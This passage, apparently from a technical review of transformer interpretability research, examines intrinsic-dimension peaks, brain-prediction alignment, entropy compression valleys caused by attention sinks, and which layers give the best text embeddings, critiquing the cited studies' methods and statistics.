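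They ran GRIDE on groups of 10,000 sequences, with k usually around 32, and halving or doubling k changed the results little. The dimension was on the order of 10 at every layer. In four of the models, the high phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, lower than the first except in OLMo. The novels gave lower peaks than the other two corpora, but at nearly the same depth.

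In the most useful control, Cheng and colleagues put the words of each corpus in random order before cutting it into sequences, and the dimension then stayed low at all layers. The shuffled sequences used the same words in the same proportions, so a varied vocabulary can't produce the peak by itself. As Pythia was trained, the dimension grew at every layer and the peak became more pronounced. The peak was also higher in larger versions of Pythia, though it rose much less from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters than from 2.8 to 6.9 billion.

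The experiment used twenty-word inputs, which are much shorter than a typical document. Repeating it on OPT and Pythia with 128-token sequences from the Pile gave very similar results, but those sequences are still only about a paragraph long.

### Why they read it as abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the model's first full linguistic abstraction of the text. They argue that by that depth the hidden state represents syntax and meaning instead of the input's surface form, and that the later layers use this representation to predict the next word.

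The information imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as the dimension, so texts that are neighbours at that depth were often far apart in the first layer. The peak layers also predict neighbours in later layers less well than other layers do. However, neighbours in the peak layers of one model tend to be neighbours in the peak layers of another, with low information imbalance (below 0.1). Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predict the other models' neighbours better than the other models predict theirs. Some layers outside the peaks also agree across models, so agreement does not require a high dimension.

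Probes' accuracy on sentence length starts to drop sharply at the beginning of the peak or shortly before it. Probes also become worse at identifying which words a sentence contains, although this partly recovers later, presumably because the model is preparing to output a word. Probes that detect two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a randomly replaced word (as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility") reach or approach their best scores within the peak. In OPT, both the peak and these changes come later. This is better evidence that they are linked than the agreement among the other four models, where any change in the middle layers would coincide with the peak.

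However, the syntactic part of the claim rests on only one test, which uses swapped words. Cheng and colleagues left out five other tests from the same collection, three because scores were near the maximum at all layers and two, on phrase structure, because the results were hard to interpret.

The representations also become useful for other tasks in the layers where dimension peaks. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments reached their highest accuracy in these layers and kept it in later ones.

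Models whose peak began earlier predicted text better. Cheng and colleagues compared the depth at which the peak begins with surprisal, the model's average prediction error, and found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). A plausible reason is that an earlier analysis leaves more layers for refining the prediction. Higher peaks also tended to go with lower surprisal, but that correlation, −0.46, was not significant (p = 0.09). The 15 data points come from five models on three corpora, and a model's peak begins at nearly the same depth on all three, so for the first correlation the sample is closer to five than to 15. With five independent models, even a perfect rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 0.017.

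### Meaning in the valley

In an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found that semantic content was instead strongest after the peak, where the dimension reaches a low point. They worked mainly with proteins and images. In ESM-2, a family of transformers that read proteins as sequences of amino acids, the dimension climbed to between 20 and 32, depending on model size, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half the network.

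The test of meaning was the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours, excluding close relatives, that belonged to the same superfamily, which indicates a distant common ancestor. This share rose gradually in the layers where dimension peaked, reached about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers and dropped to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Image GPT, which predicts pictures pixel by pixel, behaved similarly. In its largest version, the dimension peaked at 32 and dipped to 22 at about 40% of depth, where neighbouring images most often showed the same kind of object.

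Valeriani and colleagues call their work on language a preliminary exploration. In Llama 2 70B, on sentences from film reviews, the dimension had three peaks with two valleys between them. Sentences with neighbouring representations most often shared a sentiment in the first valley, about 30% of the way through the layers.

The two studies differ in more than their subject matter:

| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
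|---|---|---|
| Main data | Proteins and images | Short English texts |
| Vector for each input | Average over tokens | Last token |
| Test of meaning | Do nearest neighbours share a label? | Can a trained classifier find the label? |
| Where meaning is strongest | In the valley after the first peak | From the peak onwards |

The third row could explain much of the disagreement. In a simple example, three texts each have two coordinates, and the first is 1 for sport and −1 for politics. Two sport texts are at (1, 0) and (1, 6), and a politics text is at (−1, 1). A classifier can identify the topic perfectly from the first coordinate, but the first sport text is closer to the politics text (2.2 units away) than to the other sport text (6 units away). If a later layer shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth, the two sport texts are only 0.6 units apart and become nearest neighbours. The dimension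 has fallen and the topic now determines the distances, although a classifier could already identify the topic in the earlier layer.

So both findings can be true. Information about meaning may become readable while the dimension is high, then dominate the distances between vectors once the model has compressed the rest. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their probes stay accurate after the peak. For language, their evidence on when meaning becomes readable is much stronger, covering five models and several tasks, while the evidence for the valley comes from one sentiment dataset. Running both tests of meaning on the same vectors would show how much of the difference comes from the test and how much from pooling or the type of data, but neither study did this.

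### The layers that best predict brain activity

The peak in dimension also coincides with the layers that best predict activity in the human brain. Cheng and Antonello (2024, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*) used scans of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. They gave the same words to three sizes of OPT and to Pythia 6.9B, with at least 256 tokens of context. They then fitted a linear regression from each layer's hidden states to the activity at each point in the brain. They estimated the dimension separately, on 20-word sequences from the Pile.

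Across the layers of the OPT models, dimension and the accuracy of the brain predictions correlated at 0.85, after adjusting for the length of the vectors. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, brain predictions were most accurate at layer 17, and the error in predicting the next word fell sharply from that layer on. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the model first composes a rich representation of the text and then narrows it down to a prediction, and that the first phase is the one that resembles the brain.

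The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that peak in the middle of a network will correlate. Pythia's training history is more convincing, because both peaks emerged together, moved during training and ended up at layer 13. The relationship also doesn't depend on the nearest-neighbour method, since counting the linear directions needed to cover 99% of the variance gave correlations about as high.

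A larger follow-up, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, added more models and recordings from electrodes in nine people's brains. These are the rank correlations between a layer's dimension and how well it predicts brain activity:

| Models | fMRI | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Three speech models | 0.40 | 0.29 |
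| All nine | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The link is strong for language models as a group, but not for every model. In the smallest Pythia model, the fMRI correlation was only 0.33 and not significant.

The follow-up also tested whether a high dimension makes a layer good at predicting the brain. Training a speech model directly on brain scans improved its predictions and raised both its dimension and its semantic content. To test whether raising the dimension would in turn improve prediction, the researchers assigned each word random features and increased their dimension. Brain predictions from these features levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with the measured activity, while the best layers of the real models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that the high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. It can still indicate which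 layers contain these features.

Vector length, meaning the number of entries in a vector, is another possible confounder. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, one of which found that the advantage of larger models shrinks or even reverses after controlling for vector length. This complicates comparisons between models but not between the layers of one model, whose vectors all have the same length.

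The layer that best predicts brain activity can come after the peak in dimension. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict activity in visual areas of the brain. In both Qwen3 and KaLM Embedding, the predictions were best immediately after the last high-dimensional phase, which is closer to where Valeriani and colleagues would expect to find semantic information.

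### Longer texts and newer models

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, repeated the basic measurement on 100-word sequences from Wikipedia. They used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including the newer Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. The dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and peaked again late in the network in OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The 100-word sequences had higher dimensions than the 8- to 18-word sentences in the paper's other experiments, so absolute values from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

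Their main experiments compared sentences with different structures but nearly the same vocabulary. One sentence in each pair chained four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", and the other nested them with "that". The dimension was the same for both kinds in the early layers. It became higher for the nested sentences at or just before the peak, except in Qwen2.5, where the difference appeared much earlier. When the sentences had only two clauses, there was little or no difference. In four of the six models, removing a single layer in the peak region changed the predicted next word more often than removing one a little before or after it.

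Another contrast did not follow this pattern. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" had a higher dimension than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but mostly before the peak, and in four models the order reversed after it. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the early difference comes from matching a subject with a distant verb. A model therefore can't be handling all grammar at the peak.

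Dimension also rises and falls across the layers of smaller models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six models with vectors of length 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions of about 5 to 38 on multiple-choice questions. In that study, Llama models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to answer more accurately. A good model may therefore have a high peak dimension and a low dimension in the last layer.

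These studies extend the result to paragraphs and to models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they do not show that the peak stays at the same depth for a document of several thousand tokens.

### Final words can change the estimate

Most of these studies represent a text by its last token, so their estimates depend on which words the texts end in. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured this effect in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* by cutting Wikipedia passages so that each ended at a chosen noun in its fourth sentence. Every sample contained 10,000 passages, but the number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

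Passages that end in the same noun form a cluster. If each noun ends 400 passages and GRIDE uses neighbours only up to the 64th, all the neighbours can share the same final noun, and the estimate describes how context changes that noun's representation. If each noun ends only four passages, most neighbours must end in other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns relate to each other. The switch occurs when the number of different nouns reaches the number of passages divided by the number of neighbours, here 10,000/64, or about 156. Adding nouns lowers the estimate until that point and raises it afterwards. Osman and colleagues confirmed the position of the switch in eight models and with a second estimator. Controlling for this effect reversed an apparent difference between nouns and prepositions.

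The middle peak appeared at all six neighbourhood sizes tested and on both sides of the switch, so it is probably a real feature of how the layers arrange texts.

A second peak in the late layers is more doubtful. Passages with the same final noun begin to move apart in these layers. In the most varied samples, the share of neighbours with the same noun fell from nearly 1 in the early and middle layers to between 0.2 and 0.4 at the end. A sample close to the switch can therefore cross it as it passes through the network, producing a sharp late peak that Osman and colleagues regard as an artefact. Samples of ordinary text mix very common and very rare final words, so the late peaks in the other studies may partly have the same cause.

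The result also qualifies the idea that the input neighbourhoods are lost at the peak. At the start, texts with the same final word are close together almost by definition. If nearly all of a text's neighbours still end in that word at mid-depth, much of the change must be reordering among those texts. The comparison of nested and chained clauses is more reliable, because both sentences in each pair end in the same verb.

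### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more fundamental objection. Almost all neural network layers are Lipschitz maps, which means they multiply the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a map cannot spread a line out into a sheet, so the true intrinsic dimension can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. Yet when they ran GRIDE on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers, as in the other studies. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They also show that TwoNN and a related estimator greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high.

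The theorem applies in the limit where the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing, but an estimate from 10,000 texts always has a finite scale. For example, if 1,000 points lie in a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, neighbours are typically much farther apart than the strip is wide, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after, but the rise still reflects a real change in the representation, because differences across the strip that were negligible are now as large as those along it.

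The theorem covers the hidden states of all tokens together. Attention brings information from other tokens into the last token's vector, so that vector can gain new variables without violating the theorem.

Schulte and Rügamer are right that the numbers should not be taken as the true dimension of language in a model. The location of the peak is more robust, since independent probe results also change there and the peak disappears when the words are shuffled. Intrinsic dimension is also of little use for judging how evenly the texts spread out overall. A long, narrow, densely filled strip has two local dimensions but nearly all its variance in one direction, and a layer can similarly have a high intrinsic dimension and a low matrix-based entropy.

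## Compression in the middle layers and the quality of document embeddings

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its principal directions. In many decoders it falls sharply in the middle layers, roughly where the intrinsic dimension peaks. The middle layers also often give better embeddings (vectors for searching, grouping or classifying texts) than the last layer, and several researchers believe this is connected to the drop in entropy.

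### Entropy as a number of directions

Write N vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair. Each eigenvalue of K is the total squared length of the vectors along one principal direction. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives shares p(1), p(2) and so on, which add up to 1. The entropy is

S = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

and exp(S) is the effective number of directions. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.168, or 1.2 directions. Four equal shares give 1.386, or exactly 4. The calculation doesn't subtract the average vector first, so anything that all the vectors have in common counts as a direction too.

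The vectors can be the tokens of one text, which gives the *prompt entropy*, or the averages of many texts, which gives the *dataset entropy*. Either entropy can be at its minimum while the other is at its maximum. Suppose there are two texts of two tokens each. If both tokens of one text are at (1, 0) and both tokens of the other are at (0, 1), the prompt entropy is minimal because each text has only one direction, but the dataset entropy is maximal because the two averages are orthogonal. If instead each text has one token at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the prompt entropy is maximal, and the dataset entropy is minimal because the averages are identical.

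### 32 tasks and a valley

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models as a source of embeddings. They used the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. They also included LLM2Vec, a group of decoders that its developers retrained as embedders with attention in both directions. The 32 tasks, whose texts are mostly short, came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) and covered classification, clustering, reranking of search results, sentence similarity and matching pairs such as duplicate questions.

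In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier paper by the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), *Does Representation Matter?*, gives average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks where the last layer was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
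| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7 | 66.8 | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8 | 53.3 | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9 | 50.9 | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so if they were all equally good and the highest-scoring layer were random, some layer other than the last would score highest on 96% of the tasks. The size of the improvement is more convincing, although choosing the best layer by its test score inflates it somewhat.

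Skean and colleagues then measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text. In Pythia it dropped steeply in the middle layers and rose again towards the final layers, a pattern now called the compression valley. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's changed little. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. An image model that predicts patches in order, as a decoder predicts words, also had a valley. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the valley to training a model to predict what comes next. In their view, a decoder filters out non-local detail in its middle layers, while BERT processes the whole text at once and has less need to discard information.

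Skean and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which was further pretrained on mathematics and given chain-of-thought fine-tuning, meaning training on solutions that spell out their intermediate steps. Prompt entropy was higher in the mathematical version and varied less between examples. They conclude that chain-of-thought fine-tuning helps a model preserve context for later steps. But the extra pretraining could have had the same effect, and higher entropy does not by itself show that the additional directions contain useful context.

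Two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 show why entropy is a poor measure of quality. Both represented a text more consistently than the original Llama 3 when researchers added typing errors to it, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower.

According to a theorem in the same paper, high prompt entropy leads to high dataset entropy. The proof omits a step the definition requires, which is dividing the eigenvalues by their sum. With that step restored, the dataset entropy of N texts is about ln N whether the prompt entropy is high or low. This result uses the paper's assumption that the texts' averages point in random directions, and it holds as long as N is much smaller than the model's width.

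### How one token makes a valley

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even if no earlier token contains anything relevant. In that case, the head can put most of its weight on an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the token it is updating.

The sink's hidden state, by contrast, has a very large norm because of the massive activations described earlier. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these activations appear abruptly in one layer, and the hidden state's direction then stays stable.

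Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a vector forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The vectors then have a total squared length of M + αR along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum over all directions, so it cannot be smaller, and

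p(1) ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a document has 999 ordinary tokens whose vectors all have length 10 and are at right angles to each other, so they have 999 effective directions. Adding a sink vector of length 1,000 at right angles to all of them gives M = 1,000,000 and R = 99,900. The sink's direction now has 91% of the total squared length, and the effective number of directions falls to 2.5, although the other 999 vectors haven't changed.

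Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six decoders with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The first token's vector grew in length by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and at the same depth entropy dropped sharply and many attention heads began attending to that token. Layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The results were similar for code, web text and harder mathematics, and for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though the researchers tested those larger models on a single prompt.

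To test causation, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start marker in Llama 3 8B:

| Measurement in the middle layers | Normal model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Heads with a sink on the first token | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| Length of the first token's vector compared with others | About 100 times | At most twice |

In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in several stages, and the compression disappeared only after the researchers blocked every stage. This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the valley in these models. It is less clear how much of the valley disappears in Llama, because the paper gives the entropy in bits but labels its plots "normalized". If the entropy of 0.5 without the sink is in bits, it corresponds to only 1.4 directions, so the tokens are still highly compressed.

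The first token's huge vector explains the valley better than the attention pattern does. In some models, heads still attended to a sink after the compression had gone. GPT OSS by design lets each head attend to nothing, yet it still develops a huge first-token vector and a valley. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the model creates the same imbalance by shrinking every one except the first.

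A single sink token may not explain every entropy valley. *The Router Within* (2026) studied a 64-layer model that reads descriptions of skills for an AI agent, and dropped the longest token vector before calculating the entropy. The entropy still fell from 4.01 to 1.83 across one layer, or from about 55 directions to 6 if the logarithms are natural. But dropping only one token leaves any other massive activations in place, such as those on full stops and newlines. Removing all of these tokens would show whether the ordinary words are also compressed.

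A valley caused by one sink should be shallower in a long document, unless the sink's vector is longer or other tokens develop massive activations. If the vector lengths are the same as in the example, a document of 100,000 tokens has an R of about 10 million, and the sink's direction has only 9% of the total. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cut their mathematics prompts at 1,024 tokens, so those prompts don't test this prediction.

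A language model can predict text well without the collapse in its middle layers. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained decoders whose middle layers read and write only part of the residual stream. This reduced the collapse, and the models predicted text slightly better than ordinary decoders with the same number of parameters. At 2 billion parameters, their loss (average prediction error) was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for the ordinary decoder.

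### Why dimension can peak in the valley

Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension at a similar depth to the valley in prompt entropy. One measure can rise while the other falls because they compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, whereas prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text.

Each text has a start marker and two words. The numbers a and b vary independently between 1 and 2 from text to text. In the middle layer, attention has copied b into the last word, and the start marker has become a sink.

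| | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | (1, 0, 0) | (100, 0, 0) |
| First word | (0, 0, b) | (0, 0, b) |
| Last word | (0, a, 0) | (0, a, b) |
| Effective directions within a text | 2.4 to 3 | About 1.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the last words across texts | 1 | 2 |

The last token now carries information about the first, so the vectors for the last tokens of different texts fill a square instead of a line. Within each text, the sink token outweighs all the others, but it is left out of the calculation of intrinsic dimension, which uses only the last token of each text.

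The two measures can differ even on the same vectors, as in the long, narrow strip of the previous section.

### Does compression improve embeddings?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test on 32 MTEB tasks with larger decoders. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, where they were 10–20% higher than in early and late layers. The researchers divide the network into three phases: early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while attention sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine the next-word prediction. They argue that embeddings benefit from the compressed phase because it keeps the main structure of a text and discards irrelevant detail.

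The sink carries little content. Leaving it out of the calculation raises the entropy without changing any other token's vector, so the low entropy it causes can't make the other vectors better embeddings. The sink could still help indirectly, by limiting how much the tokens mix. Testing that would require removing the sink and measuring embedding scores, but the ablations above measured only entropy, attention and vector length.

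Mamba also counts against compression as the main cause. It has no attention and its entropy changes only slightly, yet its best layer beat its last by 4 points. A simpler explanation that fits all these models is that the last layers specialise in predicting words, the training task, which makes them less useful for other tasks.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a disadvantage in the middle layers, rather than an advantage. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two trained embedders on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but not its meaning. For example, if the original is "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase is "The cat was chased by the dog" and the distractor is "The cat chased the dog". A layer succeeds if it places the original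 and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

When tokens were averaged, success often dipped at mid-depth and recovered in the upper layers. Scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped there, and most models did best in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. The weak region, at 40–60% of depth, was where entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise again. But one of the embedders, KaLM, which uses attention in both directions, had a similar weak region even though its entropy is nearly constant, so low entropy can't be the only cause of poor scores.

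Averaging may explain part of the dip. Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages all tokens. If these include a start marker with a huge vector, the marker largely fixes the direction of every average, and the remaining differences in direction depend on the *sum* of the other tokens' vectors. Suppose those vectors average (0, 1) in an eight-word sentence and in its twelve-word paraphrase, but (0.3, 0.95) in an eight-word distractor. The sentence's sum is 4 away from the paraphrase's but only 2.4 away from the distractor's, so the distractor ends up closer because it has the same length as the sentence. Averaging can't explain the whole result, since last-token vectors also improved little at these depths.

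The results may also conflict because some studies train a classifier on the vectors and others measure the distances between them. In *The Router Within*, the lowest-entropy layer was the second worst of 34 when the researchers ranked 4,000 documents by plain cosine similarity. The correct document was among the top 20 in 50% of searches, compared with 92% at layer 60 of 64. Yet when they trained a projection to compare the vectors, the same layer was the best of six. The layer's vectors contained the information needed to match documents, but raw distances did not reflect it. Rizwan and colleagues found a dip with trained classifiers too, so this difference in method explains only some of the conflict.

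### Newer models and trained embedders

The most careful comparison of 2026 gives the middle layers only a small advantage. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained classifiers on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The 24 tasks covered 31 languages. They left the start marker and other special tokens out of the average, which removes the most common sink. At 60% of depth, they tested both the residual stream and the rescaled copy of it that the feed-forward block receives. These are the changes in accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points:

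| Model | Accuracy at the last layer | Residual stream at 60% | Rescaled copy at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Across all nine models, moving to 60% of depth gained an average of 0.5 points with the residual stream and 2.4 points with the rescaled copy. One likely reason for the difference is that rescaling gives the token vectors similar lengths, so a few long ones can't dominate their average. Rescaling could also suit the classifier, whose penalty on large weights makes it sensitive to the scale of its input.

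The benefit also depended on the task. In the residual stream, the middle layer was better on all eight sentiment tasks, by an average of 3.8 points, but 0.6 points worse on the eight tasks that involved sorting news by topic. These results give little reason to prefer the middle of the residual stream for embeddings meant mainly to capture a document's subject.

Other work with untuned decoders finds the best layers somewhat later than the middle. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) built embeddings from the value vectors of Llama 2's attention heads, averaged over ranges of layers. On 14 MTEB tasks, layers at 50–85% of depth scored 51.8, while those at 20–50% scored 42.1. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used prompts that lead the model to condense a sentence's meaning into the last token. With Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the second-to-last layer was the best or nearly the best. Such a prompt turns the embedding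 into a kind of next-word prediction, which may be why such a late layer works well.

For models trained as embedders, the advantage of earlier layers is smaller and less consistent. LLM2Vec gained 2.1 points from its best layer. In tests by Rizwan and colleagues, the trained embedders changed little or improved slowly in the middle layers, then improved sharply. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested embedders that handle both text and images. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored almost the same at layer 20 (80.16) as at the last layer (80.10), while jina-embeddings-v4 did best at its last layer, by more than 2.5 points. These tests varied only the layer that supplied separate token vectors for detailed matching and always took the pooled vector from the last layer, so they provide little evidence about using a single vector per document.

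We would expect most embedding models to work best at a late layer, because developers train the final layer to produce similar vectors for related texts, and it no longer has to support next-word prediction. The middle-layer advantage is therefore mostly found in models that were not trained to produce embeddings. Even in those models, the best layer varies with the task, the pooling method and the point within the layer where researchers extract the vector.

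## When grammar is resolved and words take on the document's subject

An average over a document's tokens hides the differences between its words. "The" has little meaning of its own and depends on the words around it, while "tumour" points to a medical subject wherever it appears. If a model works out grammar by combining words, the representations of these two words should change differently from layer to layer.

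*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (August 2026) tests this on whole documents instead of short prompts. The researchers ran 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words through two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used software to label each word's part of speech, then compared content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with function words (pronouns, prepositions, and determiners such as "the" and "a"). They treated proper nouns separately.

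### Dimension by part of speech

At every layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension around each document's words and averaged it separately for each part of speech. Like TwoNN and GRIDE, their estimator relies on how the volume of a ball grows with its radius. It counts how many neighbours lie within a certain distance of a word (the large ball) and how many lie within a fixed fraction τ of that distance (the small ball):

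d = ln(mean count in the small ball / mean count in the large ball) / ln τ

If determiners average 40 neighbours in the large ball, and 14 lie within nine tenths of its radius, the dimension is ln(14/40)/ln(0.9), or about 10. The neighbours can be any kind of word, but they all come from the same document rather than from thousands of separate texts.

The researchers also calculated the information imbalance from each layer to the first separately for each part of speech. Suppose the nearest neighbour of one "the" at layer 12 is "bank", which was its 300th nearest at layer 1. In a document of 1,218 words, the average length, this "the" has a value of 300/609, or 0.49, which is averaged with the values for the other determiners.

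The paper concludes that function words expand into more dimensions earlier than content words and collapse sooner. The four models fit this description to different degrees:

| Model | Where the dimension peaks |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT (encoder) | Function words have a broad plateau in the middle layers, before the peak of content words |
| BigBird (encoder) | All words share a peak at layer 13, but determiners, pronouns and proper nouns first decline |
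| Gemma-2-2B (decoder) | Function words, verbs and adverbs peak at layer 6 and again at 11 to 13, nouns and adjectives later |
| Llama-3.2-3B (decoder) | Prepositions peak at layer 4, determiners, pronouns and adverbs at 9, all words at 15, determiners and pronouns again at 19 |

ModernBERT fits best, and its determiners also contract sharply at layer 16, where their neighbours change abruptly. But in Llama, determiners and pronouns peak again after the peak that all words share, so they don't simply collapse sooner. In Gemma, verbs behave like function words. More consistently, the parts of speech differ most in the early and middle layers and become more alike in the last ones.

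The researchers suggest that the model first expands a function word's representation to allow for the many constructions the word could belong to, then compresses it once the construction is clear. Proper nouns keep more of their original neighbours than other words do, which the researchers think is because a name refers to the same thing in any sentence.

Repetition could explain part of the difference. A document of this length usually contains dozens of copies of "the" but only a few of most nouns, so the neighbours of one "the" can be mostly other copies of it. Osman and colleagues showed that such differences in repetition can change the estimate, and this study does not control for them. Comparing "the" with a noun that the document repeats equally often could test this explanation.

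### What "the" can know in a decoder

The two kinds of model differ most in how the neighbours of function words change. In the encoders, function words keep more of their first-layer neighbours than content words do, but in the middle layers of the decoders they keep fewer. The researchers attribute this difference to the direction of attention, because English determiners and prepositions usually come before the words they belong to.

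Suppose a sentence in an article about high-street branches begins with "The old bank". In an encoder, attention can copy information from "bank" into the vector for "The" in the first layer, so that vector can already represent the word's place in the phrase. A decoder computes the vector for "The" from only the word itself and the earlier sentences. The vector can reflect that a noun phrase has probably begun and that the article is about banking. The vector for "old" can also include information from "The", but "old" could still be the noun, as in "The old need care". The decoder can't represent the whole phrase until it reaches "bank". Even then the grammar may be unresolved, as it was at "man" in "The old man the boats".

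As the paper says, a decoder can establish the relation between a determiner and its noun only after processing the noun. The paper also says that the neighbours change where this relation is established, but the causal mask allows the relation to appear only in the vector for the noun or a later word. The changes in the determiner's neighbours must therefore come from the preceding text and from the model's preparation to predict the next word. By the middle layers, for example, determiners might lie close together because similar words are likely to follow them.

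Two other studies report that function words come early, but they measure when a model's predictions of the next word form. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, translated intermediate hidden states into next-word predictions. When the final prediction was a determiner, it first became the top candidate at about layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, found a similar order in the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, where predictions of conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average and those of proper nouns at 27.9. The prediction of a word forms in the vector for the word before it, so in "The old bank", the prediction of "old" forms in the vector for "The". An early prediction of a determiner therefore does not show when the determiner's own representation settles.

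### Recognising function words by their path

If function words follow characteristic paths, the geometry alone should be enough to recognise them. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* tested this on 10,000 words sampled from documents of 500 to 1,000 words. It recorded each word's local dimension and change in neighbours at every layer of all four models, then trained a logistic regression on these numbers, without giving it the word or any of its hidden states.

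The classifier separated function words from content words with an accuracy of 0.878 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.830. In the paper, 0.878 is given as the F1 score in the text but as the accuracy in the table. The published precision and recall imply that about 63% of the words were content words, so always guessing "content word" would give an accuracy of about 0.63. When the researchers shuffled each word's measurements, accuracy fell to 0.593.

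These results combine the paths through four models. With only one model, accuracy was between 0.799 and 0.814. Naming the exact part of speech, out of seven, was harder, with an accuracy of 0.529 using all four models and between 0.358 and 0.412 using one. Shuffled measurements from all four gave an accuracy of 0.171.

Dimension was usually more informative than the change in neighbours. In Gemma, dimension alone separated the two groups with an accuracy of 0.802. The change in neighbours reached only 0.603, slightly worse than shuffled measurements from the same model (0.616).

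The paper concludes that the geometry encodes grammatical role independently of which word it is. That goes too far, because the path may reflect how often the document repeats a word, and function words repeat far more than most content words. A stricter test would use words that can play more than one role, such as "that", which is a determiner in "that bank" and a pronoun in "that is closed". If the paths still differed by role, repetition could not explain the difference.

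### How function words take on the subject

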